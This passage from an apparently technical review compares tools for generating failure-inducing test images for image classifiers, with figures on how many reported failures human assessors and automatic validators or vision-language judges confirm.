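The second and third networks have the same accuracy, but people saw a 1 more often in the images that the third scored highly. Ordinary test images would not have revealed this difference. The automatic score would have misled a tester, because it was about as high for the convolutional network's meaningless images as for the ResNet's readable ones.

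Liu and colleagues found that the results for the fully connected network settled after 40 to 50 ratings per bin. With 40 bins, that is at most 2,000 ratings, or just under an hour's work at Byun and Rayadurgam's pace. Most of the experiments used 200 to 600 bins, which would take roughly 5 to 14 hours at 50 ratings each.

The method's main weakness is that it gives all possible images equal weight, and almost all of them are noise. On CIFAR-10, a network that distinguished aeroplanes from cars with 93.34% accuracy had a precision of almost zero. This is a good reason to distrust the network's confidence on meaningless input, but little evidence of how it handles photographs.

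For the same reason, the method is bad at finding true failures. If none of 50 rated images in a bin shows a digit, up to about 6% of the bin could still be digits. The sampled space includes images such as a legible 9 on grey, but nobody is likely to see one among so much static.

### Searching real photographs

A tester can avoid the static by sampling from photographs that already exist. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, built a tool called AdaVision that searches LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images with accompanying text. The photographs have no checked class labels. The user types a description, such as "stop sign", and the tool works as follows:

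1. CLIP finds photographs that match the description, and the model under test processes them.
2. The user marks some of the results as passed, failed or off-topic.
3. The tool searches again, combining the description with the photographs that failed.
4. A small classifier learns from the user's marks and puts likely failures at the top of the list.

The language model GPT-3 also generates new descriptions to try. Since the user sees the tested model's answer, they only have to decide whether it fits the picture, which is easier than choosing one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In the classification tests, a label counted as correct if it named any object in the photograph.

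Forty people with training in machine learning or a related field tried the tool, with 15 to 20 minutes per round. They found nearly twice as many failures with it as with a plain CLIP search, and 12 found at least two distinct weaknesses, compared with one using the plain search. One weakness was that ViT-H/14, a large ImageNet classifier, often labelled photographs of kitchen countertops "microwave" when they had no microwave in them.

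Gao and colleagues then checked whether the weaknesses held for new photographs. They took five descriptions for each of six classes, including bananas and brooms, and labelled 50 new photographs for each description. They compared these descriptions with ones from DOMINO, which groups a classifier's errors on a dataset and captions the groups automatically.

| Source of the photographs | ViT-H/14 failures | ResNet-50 failures |
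|---|---|---|
| Search for the class name | 1.33% | 15.7% |
| ImageNet validation set | 11.47% | 23.67% |
| DOMINO's descriptions, two versions | 7.33% and 8.6% | 25.45% and 20.44% |
| AdaVision's descriptions | 28.47% | 56.93% |

The ImageNet figures use a stricter rule for a correct answer, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. AdaVision's rates are high partly because the researchers chose the descriptions with the most failures. But they excluded photographs that users had already seen, so the rates still show that the descriptions identify real weaknesses. The users looked for these weaknesses in ViT-H/14, but ResNet-50 had them too.

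Training ViT-H/14 further on 600 of the photographs raised its accuracy on new ones from 72.6% to 91.2%. Its accuracy on matching photographs from Google rose from 76.7% to 90.6%, and its overall ImageNet accuracy stayed at 88.4%.

AdaVision can only find photographs that someone has taken and put online. Gao and colleagues warn that LAION-5B may not suit medical or satellite images, and that CLIP is less reliable at finding the right photographs for complicated descriptions. If CLIP fails to recognise a snow-covered stop sign in a photograph, the tool may never show that photograph to the user.

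### What human labels cost

When a generator has an expected class for each image, people only need to check the images that the classifier assigns to a different class. Without an expected class, people have to label every sampled image, unless they use something like disagreement between models to pick out suspicious ones.

Crowd workers are fairly cheap. *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a cost of about €124 for 2,976 assessments of generated tests, or roughly 4 cents each. The workers drew boxes around objects, which takes more effort than naming a digit. At that price, one label for each of Byun and Rayadurgam's 300,256 digits would cost about €12,500, and five labels per digit, the number Song and colleagues collected, would cost more than €60,000.

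### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model could do much of this labelling. *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, used such a model to decide whether generated pictures met particular requirements. The model's answers matched the majority of three people on 348 of 365 questions (95.3%). On 117 questions that required the model to ground its answer in evidence, agreement was 91.5% when it did so and 68.4% when it answered directly.

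The choice of model matters too. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) compared four models with expert labels for 2,400 generated outputs, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a person and a model each call 90% of images valid, they will agree on 82% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is only (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The four models' kappas were 0.81, 0.72, 0.62 and 0.47. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of 83 studies, concludes that the label "LLM-as-judge" gives readers no information about how far to trust a method's verdicts.

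Chen and colleagues had seven vision-language models and a group of crowd workers relabel Detect's boundary images. Six of the seven models agreed with people nearly as often as people agreed with one another, even though images near a decision boundary might be expected to be harder to label.

Older automatic labellers can be worse. *EquiSteer* (2026) found that CLIP systematically missed eyeglasses in generated portraits, so it used a different model for that feature.

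Human labels aren't fully reliable either. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), annotators who rechecked difficult ImageNet photographs often adopted GPT-4o's answer, and some of the earlier human corrections were inconsistent.

### When the judge makes the same mistake

As with differential testing, mistakes that the judge and the classifier both make go unnoticed. In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, images chosen because they were difficult for ResNet-50 also lowered the accuracy of eight stronger classifiers. Images chosen to be difficult for one vision-language model also caused errors in others.

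Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. The three judges in *GenOlympiad* agreed on more than 96% of the questions. If each matched people 95.3% of the time and their mistakes were independent, two judges would agree on only about 91% (0.953² + 0.047²). The judges therefore probably share many mistakes, although the people may have been wrong in some of these cases.

*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) gives a clearer example from a different task, telling real photographs from synthetic ones. Four models made 800 judgements of real photographs without calling any of them synthetic, but they recognised only 32–58% of the synthetic images. All four were biased towards answering "real", and a majority vote among them can't correct a bias they share.

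*VRIQ* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to judge whether written descriptions matched pictures, and it agreed with people on 92.8% of 1,045 descriptions. Because GPT-5.2 had also drafted the reference descriptions, *VRIQ* added a second judge from another company, Claude Opus 4.8. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since different companies may still train on many of the same web images.

Even when the overall agreement rate is high, a list of failures can also be mostly false and miss many real ones. Suppose a classifier gets 20 of 1,000 sampled images wrong, and a judge labels 950 of the 1,000 correctly. On ten of the judge's 50 mistakes, it gives the same wrong label as the classifier, and the other 40 are on images that the classifier got right. The judge will then report 50 failures, of which only ten are real, and will miss the other ten real failures.

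A person can remove the 40 false alarms by checking the 50 reported images. The ten missed failures are harder to find because they are among the 950 images on which the judge and the classifier agree. Checking 100 of those at random would reveal only about one of the ten.

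## How many generated failures survive human inspection?

The share of reported failures that people confirm varies widely. They confirmed 98 of 100 failures for handwritten digits from DLFuzz, but only 4 of 95 for house numbers from a search with Stable Diffusion. The share depends on the tool, the kind of image and the classifier under test, so a generator's own failure count is unreliable until people have checked the images.

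### Five tools judged by 220 people

Riccio and Tonella compared DeepXplore, DLFuzz, DeepJanus, SINVAD and the method by Dunn and colleagues that alters a GAN's early layers. Each tool produced 100 misclassified versions of the digit 5 for MNIST and another 100 for SVHN, with no time limit. For ImageNet, every tool except DeepJanus produced 20 misclassified pizza images.

Two people on Amazon Mechanical Turk assessed each image, and 220 took part in all. For the digits, they chose one of the ten classes or said the image showed no digit. For ImageNet, they could choose pizza, the classifier's answer, another real-world object or no real-world object. Each survey also contained one image with an obvious answer, and the researchers accepted responses only from people who got it right.

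Human inspection confirmed six of the 100 failures that SINVAD reported for house numbers. The two assessors agreed about validity for 74 of the images and judged 67 of those valid (90%), but they saw the expected 5 in only six of the 67 (9%). Most of the images looked like real house numbers but showed a different digit. One, for example, looked like a 1 to people.

The next table gives the number of true failures for each tool, calculated from Riccio and Tonella's percentages. An image on which the assessors disagreed doesn't count as a true failure.

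| Tool | MNIST, out of 100 | SVHN, out of 100 | ImageNet, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | 98 | 35 | 19 |
| DeepXplore | 69 | 41 | 17 |
| DeepJanus | 89 | 4 | – |
| SINVAD | 56 | 6 | 5 |
| Dunn and colleagues' method | 50 | 28 | 20 |

On MNIST, people could read nearly all the images except some of DeepXplore's. Its lighting change had turned a few of those almost completely white or black. The two tools that use generative models lost failures mainly because the digit had changed. Almost all their images were valid, but people still saw a 5 in only 58% of SINVAD's valid images and 54% of those from Dunn and colleagues' method.

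All five tools did much worse on SVHN. The photographs are small and blurry, which may explain some of the drop. Even DLFuzz, which makes only faint changes, often failed to preserve the label. Riccio and Tonella didn't measure how often people read unaltered house numbers correctly, so it's hard to tell how much of the drop the tools caused. Song and colleagues checked this for MNIST and found that people nearly always gave the recorded label.

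For ImageNet, Riccio and Tonella replaced SINVAD's VAE with BigGAN, a large GAN that Dunn and colleagues' method also uses. The assessors agreed on only half of SINVAD's 20 pictures and judged six of them valid, whereas they confirmed all 20 from Dunn and colleagues' method. Riccio and Tonella think this is because Dunn and colleagues' method keeps the numbers it alters within the range seen during training and SINVAD does not. That can't fully explain the difference, because the two tools did about equally badly at keeping the label on MNIST. The sample is also very small. A tool whose failures were true only 86% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 20 confirmed.

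The other main limit is that the study used one class per dataset. A 5 needs only a small change to become a 6, but few ImageNet classes look like a pizza, so the rates could be quite different for other digits and objects.

### Can a program reject the invalid images?

Riccio and Tonella ran the same images through two automatic validators, DAIV (Distribution-Aware Input Validation) and SelfOracle, to see whether either could replace human inspection. Both use a VAE trained on the same images as the classifier. A VAE reconstructs images similar to its training data better than other images, so both validators reject an image when its reconstruction is too poor. They use different criteria to decide this.

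SelfOracle measures the rebuilding error for the training images and fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to the results. The tester then chooses how many ordinary images it may wrongly reject. Riccio and Tonella chose 0.01%, so the limit θ satisfies

P(error > θ) = 0.0001

according to the fitted curve. If the curve fits well, SelfOracle rejects about one training image in 10,000.

DAIV's decoder returns an average and a spread for each pixel instead of a single value, and DAIV combines them into a fidelity score. To set a cutoff for this score, DAIV also needs images that don't belong to the task. Riccio and Tonella used pictures of clothing for MNIST, CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles for SVHN, and celebrities' faces for ImageNet. DAIV tries many cutoffs and keeps the one that best separates these images from the training data.

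Averaged over the tools and datasets, the validators agreed with people on 78% of the images, with SelfOracle about seven percentage points ahead of DAIV. Riccio and Tonella call this a good match, but people considered most of the images valid, so a rule that accepted every image would have agreed with them 88% of the time, averaged in the same way.

The individual decisions look even worse. This table adds up the results for all the tools, leaving out images on which the assessors disagreed.

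| Dataset | Invalid images, according to people | Of these, rejected by DAIV | Of these, rejected by SelfOracle | Valid images, according to people | Of these, rejected by DAIV | Of these, rejected by SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19 | 0 | 0 | 459 | 138 | 60 |
| SVHN | 70 | 40 | 29 | 296 | 78 | 47 |
| ImageNet | 6 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 0 | 0 |

On MNIST, both validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, accepted all 19 images that people could not read, so every image they rejected was readable. DLFuzz and DeepXplore add faint noise to the black background. People ignore this noise, but it was not in the VAE's training data. DAIV rejected 59 of DLFuzz's 99 valid digits, while SelfOracle accepted them all.

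On SVHN, all 29 invalid images that SelfOracle caught were black-and-white drawings generated by DeepJanus. It caught them only because it rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's drawings, including 46 that people accepted.

ImageNet causes the opposite problem. The dataset is so varied that a VAE trained on it can rebuild almost any texture, so both validators accepted every picture. People saw SINVAD's pictures as a patchwork of unrelated pieces, but the VAE could still rebuild each piece because it resembled the training data. DAIV's VAE also rebuilt many of the celebrities' faces well, so no threshold could separate them cleanly from ImageNet's photographs. The validators agreed with people on 87% of the ImageNet pictures only because most were valid.

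These validators measure whether an image resembles the training data, so they are a poor choice for a tester who wants to try images unlike it. They also don't check labels. Both accepted all 100 of SINVAD's house numbers, including the ones that no longer showed a 5.

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPNAQQAL*, trained a validator on human judgements instead. They took image classifiers pretrained on large general datasets and fine-tuned them on the images and validity judgements from Riccio and Tonella's study. Invalid examples were scarce, so they made more by slightly cropping, rotating or recolouring the ones they had, keeping a new version only if the classifier under test still misclassified it.

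DeepNaqqal agreed with people more often than six other validators, including DAIV, SelfOracle and language models that accept images, on all three datasets. Its accuracy was up to 14% higher than the best alternative's. It also worked on images from tools not used in its training, which helps testers with a new generator because they won't have images that people have already judged. But DeepNaqqal only predicts whether an image is valid. A 5 that has become a perfect 6 should pass, so someone still has to check that the original label is correct.

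People and a program can also share the work of checking test inputs. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) describes HiL-TV, which uses active learning, where a program is trained while people label selected examples. The evaluation included images from an industrial project and a set based on CIFAR-10. The industrial images are useful because most of the evidence on validators comes from the same few public datasets.

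### Fifteen generators and 364 people

Maryam and colleagues ran a similar survey for their genetic search through the latent spaces of a VAE, a GAN and Stable Diffusion. Three models and five tasks gave 15 generators. Each generator had 100 seeds and ran twice, once with a small starting step and once with a step ten times as large. Two people assessed each misclassified image, and 364 people took part. For ImageNet, participants chose from the expected class, the eight classes that the classifier predicted most often, and options for other objects or none.

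Images drop out at several points along the way. Here is what happened to Stable Diffusion's 100 seeds on two tasks, with the large step:

| Stage | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds that the classifier recognised | 95 | 87 |
| Seeds that the search turned into a reported failure | 95 | 87 |
| Reported failures that both people considered valid | 22 | 54 |
| Valid failures that still showed the expected class | 4 | 37 |

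Human inspection confirmed only 4% of the reported failures on SVHN, compared with 43% on CIFAR-10. Judged by the classifier's answers alone, the search had succeeded on both tasks with every seed it could use.

The full results are below, as true failures per 100 seeds. "Small" and "large" refer to the starting step.

| Task | VAE, small | VAE, large | GAN, small | GAN, large | Diffusion, small | Diffusion, large |
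|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 36 | 5 | 42 | 6 | 12 |
| SVHN | 7 | 8 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 29 | 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 | 9 | 23 | 23 | 39 | 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 21 | 15 | 36 | 44 | 65 | 63 |

The 30 search runs produced 1,819 reported failures. People considered 1,177 of them valid and saw the expected class in 634, or 35% of the total. The share was lowest for SVHN, at 14%, and highest for pizza, at 64%.

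The GAN found the most true failures on MNIST, while Stable Diffusion found by far the most on CIFAR-10 and the two ImageNet classes. Maryam and colleagues write that diffusion preserved up to 32 times more labels than the GAN on CIFAR-10, but their results table shows 37 images for diffusion and 5 for the GAN, which is 32 more images, or about seven times as many.

The VAE's totals for ImageNet are low mainly because so few of its seeds were usable. For teddy bears, nine of the 14 usable seeds led to true failures. Counting per 100 seeds is useful to a tester who wants to know what a generator will produce, but it doesn't separate the quality of the seeds from the quality of the search.

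The VAE was also the only one of the three models that started from real images with recorded labels, yet Stable Diffusion kept the expected class more often. Across all tasks, people saw the expected class in 54% of the VAE's valid failures, compared with 44% for the GAN and 62% for Stable Diffusion. VAEs generally produce poorer pictures, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point. It does show that a recorded label is little help once the search has changed what is in the picture.

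### Are larger steps harmless?

Maryam and colleagues conclude that larger steps speed up the search without making the images less valid or less likely to keep their label. This is true for some of the generators. On CIFAR-10, Stable Diffusion's true failures rose from 29 to 37 with the larger step, and the share of valid images hardly changed.

SVHN with Stable Diffusion is an exception, because the larger step raised reported failures from 66 to 95 but cut true ones from 15 to 4. Across all the generators, true failures rose from 271 with smaller steps to 363 with larger ones, but most of that gain came from MNIST, where the small step rarely changed the classifier's answer. The share of reported failures that were true fell from 38% to 33%. A tester would do better to try both sizes on a small batch and have someone inspect the results than to assume that larger steps are safe.

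### Why do so many failures lose their label?

A latent search usually stops at the first image that the classifier gets wrong. A good classifier will often change its answer at about the same point as a person would. Suppose a search gradually turns a 5 into a 6. A poor classifier might switch to "6" while the picture is still an obvious 5, which is a true failure. A nearly perfect classifier will keep answering "5" until the loop has almost closed, and by then people may also see a 6.

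The DeepJanus experiments fit this explanation, since people recognised the original digit more often in failures from the deliberately weakened network than in failures from the accurate one. A low survival rate can therefore partly reflect a good classifier, so it's risky to compare two generators' rates when they tested different classifiers.

A pixel-changing tool such as DLFuzz can avoid this problem because it doesn't have to generate images that fall between a 5 and a 6. It looks for noise that makes the classifier err without changing which digit people see, which is why so many of its MNIST failures survive human inspection.

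### What a low yield costs

When fewer of the reported failures are true, a tester has to inspect more images to find each one. In the worst case, SVHN with Stable Diffusion and the large step, that means about 24 images per true failure, which would take about 40 seconds at Byun and Rayadurgam's pace.

For small pictures of digits, a slow generator's false failures waste far more computer time than human time. At the speed and average number of rounds that Maryam and colleagues measured, Stable Diffusion would take nearly seven minutes per reported SVHN failure, or more than two and a half hours per true failure. Their VAE, which found eight true failures with the large step, would take less than half a minute per true failure.

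For pizza, by contrast, 65 of the 71 failures reported using Stable Diffusion with the small step were true. A tester could almost skip inspection in this case, but would need to inspect some of the failures to find that out.

In *GIFTbench*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues present their search program as a tool with a graphical interface. They warn users to interpret misclassified images with caution and say that only validated ones reliably support analysing or retraining a classifier. In their example, the classifier called a group of pizzas trifles, which suggests that it confuses a pizza seen from above with a dessert of cream and red berries. If the images really did look like trifles, retraining the classifier on them with the label "pizza" would teach it a mistake.

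### The two studies' validity rates don't match up

SINVAD's 90% validity on SVHN and the 39% for Maryam and colleagues' VAE with large steps have different denominators, so the gap between them is not enough to conclude that the newer search is much worse. Riccio and Tonella removed the images on which the assessors disagreed before calculating the share that were valid. Maryam and colleagues say that they excluded disagreements too, but their percentages still include those images in the total. For example, their 23% for Stable Diffusion is 22 valid images out of all 95.

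If Riccio and Tonella had kept the images on which people disagreed, SINVAD's rate would have been 67% instead of 90%. That is still well above 39%, but the studies also differed in their classifiers and search methods, and one tested only the digit 5. The 39% can't be recalculated without disagreements, because the published table doesn't separate images that both people rejected from those on which they disagreed.

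Counting true failures avoids part of this problem. SINVAD produced six true failures from 100 misclassified house numbers, and the VAE search produced eight from 66, so the newer search no longer looks worse once we account for the labels.

### A perfect score from black images

Mzoughi and colleagues compared DeepHunter, SINVAD, DeepFault and AdvGAN on 1,000 correctly classified images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, without using human assessors. DeepFault changes pixels to activate neurons that it associates with errors, and AdvGAN trains a GAN to produce misleading pixel changes in one step.

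To judge how natural the results looked, they used LPIPS, a measure of the visual difference between a new image and its original that relies on another network's features. Lower values mean that the two look more alike. These are the ImageNet results:

| Tool | Originals that led to at least one failure | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| SINVAD | 100% | 0.94 |
| DeepFault | 42.6% | 0.44 |
| DeepHunter | 34.0% | 0.22 |
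| AdvGAN | 32.0% | 0.30 |

SINVAD produced the most failures because it generated invalid images, including completely black ones. An ImageNet classifier has to give a black image some label, and SINVAD counts any label other than the original's as a failure. The failure count alone therefore doesn't show that its output was useless.

SINVAD produced black images because its VAE couldn't handle 300 by 300 pixel images, even after the researchers tried to adapt it. In Riccio and Tonella's earlier study, SINVAD used BigGAN instead and produced at least a few true failures. The black images are therefore evidence against using SINVAD with this VAE on images of this size, rather than against latent search in general.

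A failure rate can mislead even when the generated images are valid. On CIFAR-10, DeepHunter found at least one failure for 72% of the original images, but the classifier got only 6% of all the images DeepHunter generated wrong. The first figure is higher because DeepHunter makes many versions of each original image, and one misclassified version is enough for the original to count.

Mzoughi and colleagues report that tools with more failures generally produced less natural images. AdvGAN was an exception on MNIST, with both the most failures (99.1%) and the lowest LPIPS (0.12). LPIPS is a weak substitute for human judgement because it measures distance from the original image. A clear picture of a quite different pizza would score badly, and a 3 that has become a 5 through a change of 20 pixels could score well.

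### HyNeA's human evaluation

Weissl and colleagues compared HyNeA, which uses gradients to adjust a diffusion model, with Mimicry and with the diffusion search from Maryam and colleagues' benchmark. Annotators rated the realism of ImageNet pictures from 1 to 5 and said whether each showed an object of the expected class, with "unsure" as a third option.

| Tool | Label preserved | Realism, from 0 to 1 | Unsure |
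|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 0.79 | 0.75 | 2.5% |
| Earlier diffusion search | 0.46 | 0.44 | 7.5% |
| Mimicry | 0.29 | 0.39 | 7.5% |

HyNeA's lead was statistically significant on both label preservation and realism, but only 20 people gave valid responses, 11 for one batch of pictures and nine for the other. Their agreement was 0.34 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two raters. Weissl and colleagues call this fair. So people often disagreed about whether the object was there, and a different group might have given noticeably different figures.

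The 0.46 for the earlier diffusion search is especially uncertain because it is based on only four pictures. That search covers only pizzas and teddy bears, and each batch contained one picture of each. In Maryam and colleagues' own study, people confirmed about 70% of the search's reported failures for the same two classes, weighting the classes equally. Weissl and colleagues tested different classifiers and asked a different question, so both figures could be right. But if 70% is closer to the truth, HyNeA's advantage is much smaller than it appears in the table.

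There is a similar problem with Mimicry. Weissl and colleagues replaced its goals with their own so that all the tools would search for the same kind of failure. Mimicry was designed to find images on the boundary between two classes, where people may well be unsure too, and it works by mixing in parts of the other class. A low label-preservation rate is therefore unsurprising.

The researchers weren't independent of the tools either. Vincenzo Riccio and Andrea Stocco worked on both HyNeA and the 2025 benchmark, and Oliver Weißl was also the first author of the Mimicry paper. They presumably knew how to run the older tools properly, but it would be good for another group to repeat the comparison with more pictures.

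### Do more unusual images have less certain labels?

Riccio and Tonella conclude that small pixel changes keep images valid but add little new, while generative models produce unseen images that may no longer match their label. This fits their MNIST results, where DLFuzz barely changed its seeds and had 98 true failures, while the two tools with generative models had 56 and 50.

The other results in their table are more mixed. DeepJanus, which redraws a digit's strokes, still had 89 true failures on MNIST, because its curves describe handwriting well. Dunn and colleagues' method, which used a generative model, beat both pixel-changing tools on pizzas, but only by one to three pictures. A good representation of the images seems to matter at least as much as whether a tool changes pixels.

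Separating the starting image from the change also helps. A 5 from a generative model can be new without any search, and a small change to it is no more likely to alter the digit than a small change to a 5 from MNIST. Riccio and Tonella suggest using this by having a generative model produce new images, a validator filter them, and a pixel-changing tool search for failures close to the images that pass.

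HyNeA works in a broadly similar way, but it changes the picture through the diffusion model rather than pixel by pixel. It penalises large departures from its first picture, which is probably much of the reason it preserves labels better, although nobody has checked the first picture's label.

Results from *DILLEMA*, which rewrites a picture's caption and redraws the picture to match, also suggest that fairly large changes can keep the original label correct. People saw the original class in 299 of 300 edited ImageNet pictures. In edited driving scenes, the road remained recognizable in 98.9% of pictures and vehicles in all of them. The figure for pedestrians was 84.6%, but it was based on only 13 usable answers.

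The 99.7% isn't comparable with the other studies' figures, because the 300 pictures were a random sample of everything the tool produced. The other studies showed people only the pictures that the classifier got wrong, and pictures that have changed class are much more likely to be among those. If the classifier had got ten of the 300 wrong, including the one that had changed class, only 90% of its reported failures would have been real. DILLEMA also starts from labelled photographs, so it's better evidence about large changes than about doing without a known label.

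A proper test of the trade-off would measure how unusual each confirmed failure was, and none of these studies did that. Weissl and colleagues came closest. HyNeA's ImageNet pictures varied more among themselves than Mimicry's did (0.18–0.19 against 0.15 on the study's measure), so its better labels didn't come with less variety. But HyNeA's pizzas and teddy bears were also generally closer to real ImageNet photographs than the other tools' were, so people may have recognised them more often partly because they were more ordinary.
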